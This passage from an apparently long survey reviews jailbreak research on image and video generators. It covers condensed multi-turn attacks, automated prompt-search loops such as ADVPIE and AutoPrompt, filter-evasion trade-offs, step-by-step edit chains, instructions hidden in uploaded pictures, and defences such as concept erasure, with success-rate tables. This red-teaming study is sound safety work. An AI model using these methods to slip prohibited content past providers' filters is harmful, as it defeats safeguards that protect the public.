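Conversational attacks therefore depend partly on a growing conversation history. Crescendo's swear-word experiment and the comparison with persistence both suggest that this history has an effect that repeated single requests would not reproduce. But some of the reported gains come from extra attempts, lenient judges and an attacker that learns from failure. An endpoint without history removes only the effect of the history, so the reported gap between multi-turn and single-turn attacks probably overstates the protection such an endpoint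 offers.

### Putting the conversation into one request

A stateless endpoint by definition reads only the current request, but that request can contain a conversation. Researchers have tested how well multi-turn attacks on chat models work when condensed into a single message. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) converted each of 537 successful multi-turn jailbreaks written by people into one message. They kept the user's turns, dropped the model's replies, and formatted the turns as a bulleted list, a numbered list or code.

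| Target | Original conversation | Range for one format | Best of three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |

The figures are the shares of conversations that produced a harmful answer. In the last column, the flattened version gets three chances and the original gets only one, so the range for a single format is the fairer comparison. By that comparison, flattening made the attack more successful against Mistral, less successful against Llama-3, and had mixed results against the two OpenAI models.

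Even so, most of the attacks still worked without the replies that Crescendo relies on. The scoring may have favored the flattened versions, because the judge considered only the last answer in each original conversation, while a flattened message asked the target to answer every question at once. Some tactics depended on the turns, such as telling the model to continue from its refusal. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) also found different results for single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same content, so results from one format are weak evidence about the other.

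An image or video model may not process the whole message. CLIP, the text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion, accepts at most 77 tokens, including the start and end markers. If a tester pastes in a flattened conversation of 600 tokens and the software cuts off the excess, the encoder receives only the harmless opening, not the final request. The resulting picture will probably be harmless even though no safeguard has worked. Moving the final request to the front would ensure that the encoder receives it, but the attack would then be little more than a direct request.

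Later open models accept more text. The image model FLUX.1 dev combines CLIP with T5, a larger language encoder that takes up to 512 tokens. The video model Wan 2.1 uses a multilingual relative of T5 with the same limit. Both would still cut off the end of a 600-token conversation. The published code for Qwen-Image, whose encoder is a language model that can also process pictures, allows 1,024 tokens, enough for the whole conversation. Some software for older models splits a long prompt into pieces and encodes each one, which keeps the full text but may weaken the connection between a word and what it refers to.

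OpenAI limits image prompts to 32,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 tokens of English. That limit applies to the request, and OpenAI does not publish how much of the prompt the image generator's encoder uses. A tester can check by putting a harmless, easily recognised object at the end of a long prompt and seeing whether it appears in the picture. Without this check, a failed attack could mean either that the system resisted it or that the generator never received the attack text. A prompt filter may also process more of the prompt than the encoder does and block a request for something the generator would not have drawn.

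A language-model encoder can connect "draw the second one" in a flattened conversation with a description several hundred tokens earlier, whereas CLIP is more likely to treat the transcript as a jumble of things to include. But an encoder only produces vectors. The next request has no earlier reply or agreement to build on, so Crescendo's gradual build-up of compliance has no obvious counterpart.

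A prompt rewriter is more like a chat model because it writes new text. It could identify what the last line of a transcript refers to and rewrite it as an explicit description short enough for even a small encoder. It might also follow instructions hidden in the transcript, or refuse them. Flattened attacks that work on chat models could therefore work on an image endpoint with a rewriter, even if the generator behind it could not interpret the conversation.

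## Image generation: searching for one prompt that works

An attack on an image endpoint has to fit into a single prompt, but the attacker can try hundreds of prompts before finding one that works. Most automated attacks on image models store past attempts in the tester's program, as PAIR and TAP do, but they use images and error messages instead of written replies to revise the prompt.

### The search loop

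As in PAIR, the tester's program writes a prompt, sends it as a new request and revises it based on a judge's score. Here the endpoint returns an image or an error, and the judge is usually a model that can interpret images. The search ends when an image meets the goal or the program uses up its query budget, the number of requests the tester allows per goal.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, describe their attack, ADVPIE, in these terms:

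x_t = Π(h_t), i_t = T(x_t), h_t = {(x_τ, i_τ, f_τ) for every earlier round τ}

Here x_t is the prompt in round t, i_t is the image and f_t is the judge's feedback. Π is the model that writes the prompts, and T is the target. Only Π receives the history h_t. Π and the judge stay fixed during the search, so everything ADVPIE learns about the target is in the history.

For a harmless example, suppose that a provider bans pictures of umbrellas and that its prompt filter looks for the word.

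| Round | Prompt | Result | Score | What the program records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A woman with an umbrella on a rainy street | Error: blocked at the input | 0 out of 10 | The filter probably reacts to "umbrella" |
| 2 | A woman staying dry on a rainy street | A woman in a raincoat | 2 out of 10 | This wording passes but is too vague |
| 3 | A woman on a rainy street holding a round canopy on a stick above her head | A woman under an umbrella | 9 out of 10 | A prompt that works |

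The third prompt draws on both earlier results, which only the tester's program has. Although finding this prompt took three requests, anyone could now send it from a new account as a single request, with the same chance of success.

A prompt that worked once may fail the next time. In *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) resubmitted prompts that had already produced unsafe pictures. At least 95% of the prompts from their own attack worked again on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open model that they ran with an added text filter. On DALL-E 3, only 22% to 25% did. OpenAI's prompt rewriter may explain part of the difference, because it could turn the same prompt into a different description each time. A tester who reports a successful prompt should also report how often it works.

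### How much the memory contributes

ADVPIE keeps three kinds of memory: a shortlist of the prompts that produced the most harmful pictures, a comparison of the two latest attempts, and an average score for every token it has used. Tokens with a high average become more likely in later prompts, although a penalty for repetition stops the program from reusing them endlessly. The score for each attempt is

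s = 0.8 · s_img − 0.2 · s_txt

where s_img is the harmfulness of the picture and s_txt that of the prompt, each from −1 to 1. A harmful picture from a harmless-looking prompt therefore scores highest. If an API rejects a prompt, ADVPIE treats the rejection as evidence against its tokens, so a refusal also helps the search.

Ma and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and attacked a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, trying to make it produce sexual content. They used the model Gemma 3 to judge the pictures. The first two columns of figures are shares of all prompts, and the last column is one of these divided by the other.

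| Version of ADVPIE | Passed the text filter | Passed and gave a harmful picture | Harmful share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 54.8% | 37.7% | 69% |
| No structured feedback | 48.3% | 27.3% | 57% |
| No score-based guidance | 37.8% | 21.8% | 58% |
| No token averages | 45.2% | 24.5% | 54% |

The score-based guidance consists mainly of the shortlist of past successes. Removing it did more damage than removing all the structured feedback. Ma and colleagues explain that, without examples that had worked, the prompt writer drifted towards prompts that were either ineffective or too explicit to pass the filter. The shortlist mostly helped prompts get through the filter and had less effect on the resulting images.

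More than a quarter of prompts succeeded even without structured feedback, so a capable prompt writer that sees the pictures can often succeed without it. These runs cover one category on one model, and the differences could be larger or smaller elsewhere. In a longer run, success rose until about 250 rounds and then levelled off.

### Five ways to change a prompt

Rewording is the simplest approach and needs only access to the API. The program replaces words that trigger a filter with others that produce a similar picture, as in the umbrella example.

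A second group of attacks optimises individual tokens automatically, even if the result is gibberish. P4D targets a model that has had a concept removed. It searches for a prompt that makes this model's noise estimate match the original model's estimate for a prohibited prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk also uses noise estimates. Both attacks need the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which companies such as OpenAI do not release for their image models.

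Ring-A-Bell uses the text encoder, the network that converts a prompt into vectors. According to *M-ErasureBench* (2025), the attack represents a concept as the difference between the vectors of prompts with and without it. It then searches for ordinary tokens whose encoding is close to that representation. Wen and colleagues classify the attack as needing access to the model's internals, but *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calls it model-agnostic. The two descriptions are compatible if the tester uses a public encoder instead of the target's own. The prompts should then work on the target to the extent that it represents the concept in a similar way.

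MMA-Diffusion also uses the model's internal representations, along with gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the result. It can alter an uploaded picture as well as the text. Wen and colleagues list it under both kinds of access because a tester can develop prompts on an open model and then try them on a closed one.

Other attacks split a prohibited scene into descriptions that look harmless separately and put them into one prompt. DACA uses a language model to do this. This resembles the chunked requests used against chat models, except that the generator receives all the pieces at once and needs no memory to combine them.

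In the newest group of attacks, the attacker requests an image that contains harmful text. An output filter designed to detect nudity or gore may not flag a poster or a page of text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) and *TYPO* (2026) test such attacks on commercial models. These attacks have become more practical as image models have improved at rendering long passages legibly.

| What the attack changes | Examples | Access to the target |
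|---|---|---|
| Wording | SneakyPrompt, FLIRT, ADVPIE | API only |
| Individual tokens, with gradients | P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk | Model weights |
| Tokens that match an encoder's representation | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion | Weights of an encoder or a similar open model; the API to send the result |
| Arrangement of a scene | DACA | API only |
| Text inside the picture | Etch (from *Reading Between the Pixels*), TYPO | API only |

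None of these methods needs the target to remember an earlier request. A closed API prevents direct use of the methods that need the model's weights because it withholds them, and this would be equally true if the API offered a conversation.

### From SneakyPrompt to trained prompt writers

SneakyPrompt, from 2023, was among the first attacks to automate the search through an API. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. Each action replaces tokens in a prohibited prompt. The reward depends on whether the prompt passed the safety filter and how closely the image matched the original request, as measured by the image-and-text model CLIP.

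FLIRT, from the same year, leaves the language model unchanged. It puts a few example prompts into the model's input, has the model write another, and updates the examples according to the scores of the resulting pictures. The original version scored only the harm in the picture, so it often drifted towards openly harmful prompts. When Ma and colleagues reran FLIRT, they changed this score to make the comparison with ADVPIE fairer.

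Commercial testers also adopted the idea. Promptfoo's *Automated Jailbreaking Techniques with DALL-E* (2024) describes a program that started from a harmful goal and searched for a single prompt that would achieve it. Promptfoo now keeps the page as a historical reference because OpenAI has retired the models.

Later attacks do much of their learning before the search. *GenBreak* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on example prompts and then trains it by reinforcement learning against a stand-in image model. The reward combines how well a prompt gets past filters with how harmful the resulting picture is, and also favours prompts that are coherent and differ from one another. A high score on one part cannot fully compensate for failure on another, so the training discourages prompts that produce harmless pictures or that a filter would catch.

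This training needs a harm score even for images that a filter blocks. A commercial API withholds those images, so the training suits a model that the tester runs. The researchers tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with added filters, then tried each prompt once on three commercial services, and report that the prompts were also effective there. Transferring prompts this way is a stronger test than searching for them on the service itself, because the attacker can't use the service's responses to improve them.

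Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPrompt*, train a language model to add a short ending, at most 15 tokens long, to an ordinary prompt. For each token, the program tries several candidates, generates a picture for each, and keeps the endings that do best on this objective:

minimise L = −ℓ_align + λ · ℓ_per

The first term, ℓ_align, measures how closely the picture resembles a set of unsafe pictures and a list of unsafe concepts, according to CLIP. The second, ℓ_per, is high if another language model assigns the ending a low probability as English text, and λ sets its weight. It matters because some filters reject prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is. The program also penalises tokens that would form a banned word. The best endings become training examples, and the two stages alternate.

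The targets were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four different protections. ESD, Receler and AdvUnlearn change or add to the model's weights so it no longer draws a concept. SLD-MAX steers each generation away from unsafe content without changing the weights. Liu and colleagues started with prompts that did not already produce an unsafe picture, kept the training and test prompts separate, and generated three pictures per attack prompt. The paper states its success rule backwards, but the results make sense only if one unsafe picture out of three counts as a success.

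The table shows the share of test prompts that succeeded after a word filter removed those containing a banned term. P4D was the strongest of the earlier attacks overall.

| Protected model | P4D, nudity | AutoPrompt, nudity | P4D, violence | AutoPrompt, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.5% | 61.5% | 67.9% | 73.8% |
| SLD-MAX | 62.5% | 70.5% | 31.0% | 20.7% |
| Receler | 41.5% | 36.5% | 67.2% | 44.0% |
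| AdvUnlearn | 9.5% | 30.5% | 60.8% | 66.0% |

AutoPrompt came first in five of the eight comparisons, although Liu and colleagues claim the highest success overall. P4D had the advantage of using the target's weights, but the word filter penalized the older attacks, which did not try to avoid the banned words. Ring-A-Bell succeeded at most 2.5% of the time under these rules, which reflects the words in its prompts more than its ability to recover a concept.

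Part of AutoPrompt's success also came from a fixed phrase that the researchers added to each prompt by hand. Against ESD, with nudity as the goal, the phrase alone succeeded 32% of the time, the trained endings alone 17%, and the two together 61.5%. The training helped, but a tester who didn't use the phrase alone as a baseline would have overstated the training's effect.

AutoPrompt's prompts read much more naturally than the others, with an average perplexity of 167, compared with 2,776 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 11,646 for Ring-A-Bell. AutoPrompt prompts that succeeded against AdvUnlearn worked on the other three protected models 64% to 77% of the time, but those that succeeded against the other three worked on AdvUnlearn only 10% to 11% of the time. Prompts that defeat a stronger defence therefore seem to transfer better.

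The evidence for transfer to commercial services is weaker. Liu and colleagues show sample pictures from Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai, but the paper's main text gives no success rates, so the pictures show only that some prompts worked.

AutoPrompt counts as an API-only attack because it uses pictures and no gradients, but its training takes many requests. With the paper's settings, finding one ending takes nearly 700 generated pictures. After training, the language model can write endings for new prompts without querying the target. PromptTune, a prompt writer described in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2026), is also trained in advance, and it got past five kinds of safeguard without repeated queries to the target. Attacks like these leave a provider fewer failed requests to detect.

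### Passing the filter and getting the picture

A search has to satisfy conditions that pull against each other. The probability of success is a product:

P(success) = P(prompt passes) × P(picture is prohibited, given that the prompt passed) × P(picture passes the output filter, given both)

An explicit prompt makes the first factor low and the second high, and a vague prompt does the opposite. AutoPrompt's own tests show the first case. Without the penalty on banned words, the word filter blocked 87% of its prompts, and success against ESD fell from 61.5% to 9.5%.

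*GenBreak* compares its method with ART, a 2024 method that uses language models to find prompts that look harmless but lead to harmful pictures. For nudity, ART's prompts passed the filters 89% to 97% of the time but produced harmful images in only 0% to 6% of cases. A tester who reported only the filter pass rate would rate ART as an excellent attack.

ART instead aims to protect ordinary users who might receive a disturbing picture without asking for one. Even a prompt that rarely produces a harmful picture is useful for that purpose, because it may reveal a fault that no prompt filter could reasonably prevent. Such a prompt is much less useful to an attacker who wants a specific picture.

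Ma and colleagues also reran ART and the other earlier attacks, using 30 harmless starting prompts in each of 11 categories and 20 rounds of revision. They counted an attempt as successful if OpenAI's moderation model classified the prompt as safe and a judge rated at least one of three pictures harmful. For the commercial Stable Diffusion API, they replaced the moderation check with whether the service accepted the prompt.

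| Attack | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1 schnell | Stable Diffusion API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groot | 22.2% | 24.3% | 22.6% |
| ART | 45.1% | 43.8% | 40.1% |
| FLIRT | 50.1% | 49.3% | 38.3% |
| ADVPIE | 57.8% | 58.7% | 50.5% |

These rates, with Gemma 3 as judge, are far higher than *GenBreak*'s figures for ART, but they cover many more kinds of harm. They depend heavily on the judge. Google's SafeSearch, which looks for a narrower range of content, found harm in only 1.2% of ADVPIE's attempts on the commercial API. In a separate human check, at least two of three people agreed that a harmless-looking prompt had led to a harmful picture in 11% to 15% of ADVPIE's cases. ADVPIE still ranked first in that check, so its advantage over the older attacks is better supported than the rates based on Gemma 3's judgments.

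Several filters together make the search harder, because a prompt has to pass every one of them. Wen and colleagues point out that getting past one filter can also make it harder to get past another. A change that makes the wording seem safer may make the picture more obviously unsafe, so the prompt passes the text filter but the image filter blocks the result.

This is one reason why PAIR- and TAP-style search, which can judge a chat attack from one written answer, needs changes before it works well on images. Pictures vary randomly, and blocks may come from different checks. Wen and colleagues' attack, CRACK, runs its own stand-in checks to estimate which kind of filter is blocking a request. Against DALL-E 3, it succeeded on 39% to 49% of prompts, depending on the dataset, compared with about 25% or 26% for the best earlier attack on each dataset.

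CRACK assumes that the target reveals only whether it blocked a request. Error messages from OpenAI's current API can also include the stage at which it blocked the request, so testers may need less guesswork.

### Defences inside the generator

Filters leave the generator able to draw the prohibited content. Concept erasure tries to remove that ability by retraining part of the model, usually so that prompts about the concept lead to something harmless. Safety guidance works during generation. It extends the usual guidance formula with a correction, γ:

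ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w · (ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅) − γ)

As before, x is the noisy picture, c the encoded prompt, ∅ the empty prompt and w the strength of guidance. The correction γ points towards what a description of unsafe content would produce, so subtracting it moves the picture away from that content. The correction is larger when the prompt is already leading towards unsafe content.

AutoPrompt's results show that neither approach is reliable once an attacker adapts to it. Of the four protections, SLD-MAX, the safety guidance method, was the weakest against nudity but the strongest against violence. AdvUnlearn, whose training includes attack prompts, let through 30.5% of AutoPrompt's nudity prompts and 66% of its violence prompts. A defence's performance in one category is therefore poor evidence of its performance in another.

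Newer erasure methods are mostly designed to resist attacks while preserving the quality of ordinary pictures. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that its method reduced the success of P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk by about 5% for nudity and 24% for Van Gogh's style, with little effect on unrelated pictures. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) deals with a different tradeoff, in which training against more attack examples makes erasure more thorough but takes more computation.

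Erasing a concept robustly can make a model considerably worse at drawing unrelated ones. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) tested erased objects and styles with two attacks that interfere with the generation process. Against its method, HiRM-S, the attacks recovered an erased concept in 9.4% and 7.0% of cases, and the model kept 81.1% accuracy on unrelated concepts. Two other robust methods, GA and STEREO, kept only about 52%, so a model protected by either would often draw the wrong thing.

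Some attacks on erased models bypass text. *M-ErasureBench* found that erasure held up against simple text prompts but failed when the tester replaced a word with a learned vector, or started from noise calculated from a picture of the erased object. In its example, an erased aeroplane reappeared under both methods. According to *VisualErase* (2026), even defences trained against attack prompts, such as AdvUnlearn and STEREO, focus on text and the vectors derived from it.

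These failures matter a great deal for open models, whose users can control every step. They matter less for an image endpoint that accepts only text, because the caller cannot insert a vector or choose the starting noise. This restriction provides real protection, and would even if the endpoint kept a conversation history. An endpoint that accepts uploaded pictures gives the attacker another way to attack it.

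Erasure also does little to prevent harmful writing in a picture. Harmful and harmless text use the same letters, so a model that could no longer draw them couldn't produce ordinary text either. A provider has to rely on checks that interpret the meaning of the words.

### Tests on the image models of 2026

*Reading Between the Pixels* introduced Etch, an attack that hides a harmful request behind an innocent reason for showing text in a picture. The researchers tested Etch, direct requests and earlier attacks on seven commercial and open models. The table shows the results on part of AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that researchers also used to test Crescendo, PAIR and TAP. ReNeLLM is an attack designed for chat models.

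| Model | Direct request | SneakyPrompt | ReNeLLM | Etch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Banana 2 | 30% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| Google Banana Pro | 26% | 30% | 34% | 70% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 24% | 30% | 30% | 44% |
| GPT Image 1 | 26% | 28% | 28% | 42% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 34% | 36% | 38% | 82% |
| Qwen-Image | 32% | 38% | 40% | 62% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 34% | 36% | 38% | 76% |

About a quarter to a third of requests succeeded without any attack. SneakyPrompt and ReNeLLM added at most eight percentage points. SneakyPrompt targets what a picture shows, so it was unlikely to do well on a test about writing. ReNeLLM's small gain supports the view that chat attacks are much less effective on image endpoints, but Etch shows that a single-request attack designed for image endpoints can recover that effectiveness.

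*TYPO* reports even higher success rates for another attack of this kind. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in every setting on four commercial models: GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 5.0 Lite and Qwen-Image-2. On GPT-Image-2 it needed an average of 2.61 requests per goal and cost less than four cents. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack on chat models, also did fairly well in this test, so not every chat attack performs as poorly as ReNeLLM.

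Prompts that TYPO found on one model worked on another 57% to 83% of the time. GPT-Image-2 was the hardest model to transfer to, at 57% to 68%. An attacker could therefore search for a prompt on a service with weak safeguards and then send it to a stricter one.

For some harms, testers hardly need to search for a prompt that works. *FVH-Bench* (2026) asked eleven image models for pictures that do not look shocking but would serve a harmful purpose. The models refused 2.45% of these requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but it also followed the prompts most accurately. Of its pictures that the researchers assessed, 94.6% scored above 4 on the benchmark's scale for achieving the harmful purpose.

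Wan 2.7 Image Pro refused 0.9% of requests, but only 22% of its pictures scored that high. It also followed the prompts less accurately, so its lower harm score probably reflects weaker image generation more than better safeguards. A model's harm score could therefore rise as it gets better at generating images, even if its refusal rate stayed the same.

Better instructions for the filter may help. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% of these harmful pictures with a general safety policy and 90.8% when the researchers split the policy into separate conditions. However, they didn't test the improved check against an attacker who adapts to it, and an attack like ADVPIE would use each new block to improve the next prompt.

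*UniSAFE* (2026) found no sign of working filters in any of the open models it tested, while the commercial models either blocked requests or refused them in text. GPT-5 produced harmful output less often than Gemini 2.5, mainly because it refused more requests.

TYPO's success rate on GPT-Image-2 is far above the 1.09% of prompts that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT Images 2.5. The two tests used different models, prompts and definitions of harm, so the gap does not isolate the effect of searching. But TYPO could revise a prompt after each failure, as a real attacker would, while OpenAI's prompts were fixed. OpenAI has since released versions 2.5 and 2.6, so TYPO's rate may not apply to the models now on sale.

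## Images and clips sent back as input

When a caller uploads a picture that an image endpoint returned, the picture carries state (information from an earlier step that affects a later one). The caller controls the file and can keep several versions, edit them in other software, or send them to another company's model.

Microsoft's *OpenAI Image Target* gives a harmless example. PyRIT generates an image of a raccoon pirate as a baker in Spain and then, in a separate request, an image of a café in Paris. A third request contains both images and an instruction to fit the character into the café. PyRIT logs this request as the first turn of a new exchange. The request leaves out the original prompts, which are unnecessary because the image model receives both images.

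### What each request passes forward

| Request | What it carries from earlier steps | What the caller adds |
|---|---|---|
| Image edit | One or more complete pictures | An instruction |
| Masked edit | A picture | An instruction, and a mask that marks the area to change |
| Image to video | A picture | A description of what happens next |
| Remix of a clip | The identifier of a stored clip | An instruction for the new version |
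| Extension of a clip | An existing clip | A description of how it continues |

A mask helps preserve the rest of the picture, so a caller can change one detail at a time and keep a convincing face or background. In image-to-video requests to Sora 2, the uploaded picture becomes the first frame, according to Microsoft. It determines who and what is in the scene, so the text only has to describe the movement. These requests don't need to repeat the earlier instructions, although the picture may reveal some of them.

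### Is a chain of edits a conversational attack?

The model behind an image-edit endpoint never receives the earlier instructions, so anyone with a copy of the intermediate picture could send the last request from a new account. The picture could just as well be a photograph or a hand drawing.

The same chain is harder to classify in a chat assistant, because it also has the earlier messages. A tester can send the last picture and instruction several times, each time in a new chat. If the attack works as often as before, it did not depend on the earlier messages.

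Some editing instructions depend on earlier messages. *Edit-R2* (2026) trains image editors to follow rules set earlier in a session, such as using leather for all edits. A later message can then leave out the material, and the editor has to get it from the history. Existing editors do this unreliably. In one example, GPT-Image-1 and the open model BAGEL failed to add a sculpture made of cheese in the second turn. As editors improve, attacks that rely on earlier messages may become practical wherever the interface provides a history.

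Even without a history, a chain of edits gives an attacker an equivalent of Crescendo's backtracking. After a refused edit, the attacker can upload the previous picture again with different wording, and the model receives no sign of the refusal. Suppose that a chain has n edits and that each one gets through with probability p, independently of the others. A caller who saves every picture needs n/p requests on average. A caller who had to start again after each refusal would need

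(1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ(1 − p))

With four edits and p = 0.5, that is 8 requests compared with 30. Real edits are not independent, and the attacker also needs the rest of the picture to stay stable between edits, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out.

### Chain-of-Jailbreak

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a series of edits could produce pictures that a service refuses to make from one prompt. Each chain starts with a harmless-looking version and then adds a missing part, deletes an extra one, or replaces one part with another. Most pictures contained a prohibited slogan, but 19.3% of the prompts involved no slogan. In one of the milder examples, the service first writes "GPT4 will not destroy the world" and then deletes "not".

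The researchers collected 150 requests in nine categories of harm, keeping only those that all four services refused. A language model split the requests into sequences of edits, and 1,070 sequences remained after a manual check. The researchers entered these by hand on the services' websites, and three people judged the results by majority vote. The main tests used two steps per sequence.

| Service | Sequences that succeeded | Requests that succeeded, of 50 sampled | Best single-prompt attack on the same 50 |
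|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 82% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 86% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 62% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 60% | 8% |

The paper's claim of success in over 60% of cases matches the second column of figures. Each request had about seven sequences on average, so the chain attack probably had more chances to succeed than the single-prompt attacks, which each used one fixed template. The first column better indicates how often a single chain succeeds, and those rates are still well above 14%.

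The researchers expanded 50 sequences that had failed to three to five steps each, and success kept rising with the number of steps. Part of this gain may come from retrying the same goals.

The tests ran in chat products, so the services had access to the earlier instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the safeguards mainly checked the current turn and gave too little weight to the rest of the conversation. If so, the attack should also work on an image-edit endpoint with similar filters, since the instructions in the paper's examples make sense with only the picture. The researchers did not test this.

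They also proposed a defence called Think-Twice Prompting, in which the model describes a picture before making it and decides whether it is safe. They tried the defence on 40 sequences that had succeeded against all four services. The description alone stopped 26% of them on average, the safety decision alone 94%, and both together 97%. Some of these sequences might have failed on a second attempt even without the defence, and the paper's main results do not report how many harmless edits it would refuse. The defence also needs a language model that can reason about the picture before the generator draws it, and an endpoint that only generates images may not have one.

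### Instructions inside the picture

More recent tests of image editors use a single request but put more of the instruction in the uploaded picture. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves the text field empty and gives the whole instruction through marks, arrows and writing on the picture. Its benchmark has 1,054 such pictures.

Their attack success rate counts every request that the system did not refuse, even if the resulting edit was blurry or meaningless. A second measure counts only valid edits with a high harm score. The two rates were 70.3% and 52.0% for GPT Image 1.5, and 80.9% and 70.6% for Google's Nano Banana Pro. The second measure is closer to what most people would call a successful attack.

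Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, divide the editing instruction between text and a second picture, so that neither specifies the whole edit. The text names something in the photograph, and the second picture uses icons to show what should happen to it. In a harmless version, the text might name a park bench while the second picture shows a plus sign and an umbrella. They compared three ways of requesting the same 766 harmful edits. The table shows the share of requests that led to a valid, high-risk edit.

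| Editor | Instruction in text | Instruction on the picture | Split between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 16.0% | 55.1% | 62.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 37.1% | 61.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 43.2% | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 50.2% | 73.6% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase came from moving the instruction out of the text. GPT Image 2 was by far the safest editor when the instruction was given as text, but it was no safer than Qwen when the instruction was split. Splitting reduced refusals by 17 percentage points for Qwen and 12 for Seedream, but high-risk edits rose by less than one point. Counting every accepted request as a success would have greatly overstated how well splitting worked against these two models.

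The icons were much less effective without accompanying text. In a smaller test on 100 cases with GPT Image 2, splitting the instruction between text and icons led to a high-risk edit 54% of the time. Putting the whole instruction into icons lowered the rate to 8%, although the model refused slightly fewer requests. Rates also varied widely by type of harm. GPT Image 2 produced high-risk edits for 2% of requests in its safest category and 87% in its riskiest.

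A provider might extract any writing from the picture and check it along with the prompt. Ye and colleagues found that this rejected 78.2% of requests with the instruction written on the picture but only 4.1% of the split requests, because their icons contain no words to extract. The best defence they found has a model work out the target of the edit, the action and any added content, then judge the complete edit. It rejected 93.1% of the harmful split requests.

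With the safety criterion that produced that figure, the defence accepted only 11 of 100 harmless split requests. A looser criterion raised this to 60, but the defence then rejected only 66.8% of the harmful ones. Hou and colleagues had less success with a simpler version, which asks the editor's own vision-language model whether the result would be safe. On a locally run version of Qwen-Image-Edit, it reduced high-risk edits from 90.3% to 61.7%.

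A picture can also carry an attacker's information into someone else's edit. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) studies images from one model that influence the output of a different editor, for example by adding unwanted branding. The second provider may have no record of how the image was made. An attacker can also combine models so that the safeguards on one have nothing to detect. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers generated harmless pictures with a powerful closed model, then used an unprotected local model to make them harmful.

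### From a still picture to a clip

Image-to-video models allow a similar attack, but the harm may appear only once the picture starts to move. *VII* (2026) rewrites a prohibited request in neutral terms and places it on a safe picture, along with boxes and arrows showing what should move and where. The text prompt only tells the model to follow the instructions in the picture. The next section covers attacks on video models that use text alone.

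The researchers tested four commercial models. The table gives results on the first of their two datasets, with an automatic classifier as judge.

| Model | Direct request succeeded | VII succeeded | Direct request refused | VII refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 36.0% | 81.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 34.5% | 51.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 24.5% | 53.0% | 57.0% | 21.5% |
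| PixVerse V5 | 29.0% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 0% |

Veo still refused about a fifth of requests in the first dataset and 37.5% in the second, although the paper claims that the attack reduces refusals to near zero. Veo refused 60% of the first dataset's requests for sexual content, and only 14% succeeded.

Kling refused almost nothing even when the researchers asked directly, so fewer refusals cannot explain why the success rate more than doubled. The boxes and arrows may have made the requested action clearer to the model, or a hidden safeguard may have softened harmful text prompts. Removing the boxes and arrows, along with the references to them, reduced success on PixVerse from 83.5% to 32.5%, which supports the first explanation. On Veo it also raised refusals from 21.5% to 51.0%, so the symbols seem to have helped requests get past the filters as well.

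RunawayEvil, another attack on image-to-video models, adjusts both the image and the text prompt. According to *VII*, it uses reinforcement learning to develop strategies that produce an image-editing instruction and an accompanying text prompt. It resembles the search loops used against image endpoints, but has a second input to vary.

An attacker can sometimes get harmful output without hiding anything in the picture. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 392 pairs of a starting frame and a text prompt, in ten categories of harm. In many pairs, the frame and the prompt are each harmless on their own. For example, a picture of two presidential candidates and a request for "these two people" to hug could produce convincing footage of an event that never happened.

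The researchers had GPT-4o score the resulting videos for harm. The open model CogVideoX had the highest average score, 44.5, and Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest, 17.1. The scores measure severity, so 44.5 doesn't mean that 44.5% of attacks succeeded. Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest quality score, 46.9 compared with 66.8 for CogVideoX, and some of its apparent safety probably came from failing to follow the prompt. All five models tested are now old, and better ones may carry out the same requests more faithfully.

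The researchers report that, on these pairs, guard models that checked only the text or only the picture had an 80% failure rate across seven of the ten categories. ConceptGuard is designed for this problem. According to *VII*, it combines the picture and the text into a single representation, looks for risky concepts in it, and can edit both inputs before generation. A combined check has a much better chance of recognising the fake hug. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that it must also correctly identify the intended change, and that a strict check may block many ordinary edits.

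### Grok and plain requests

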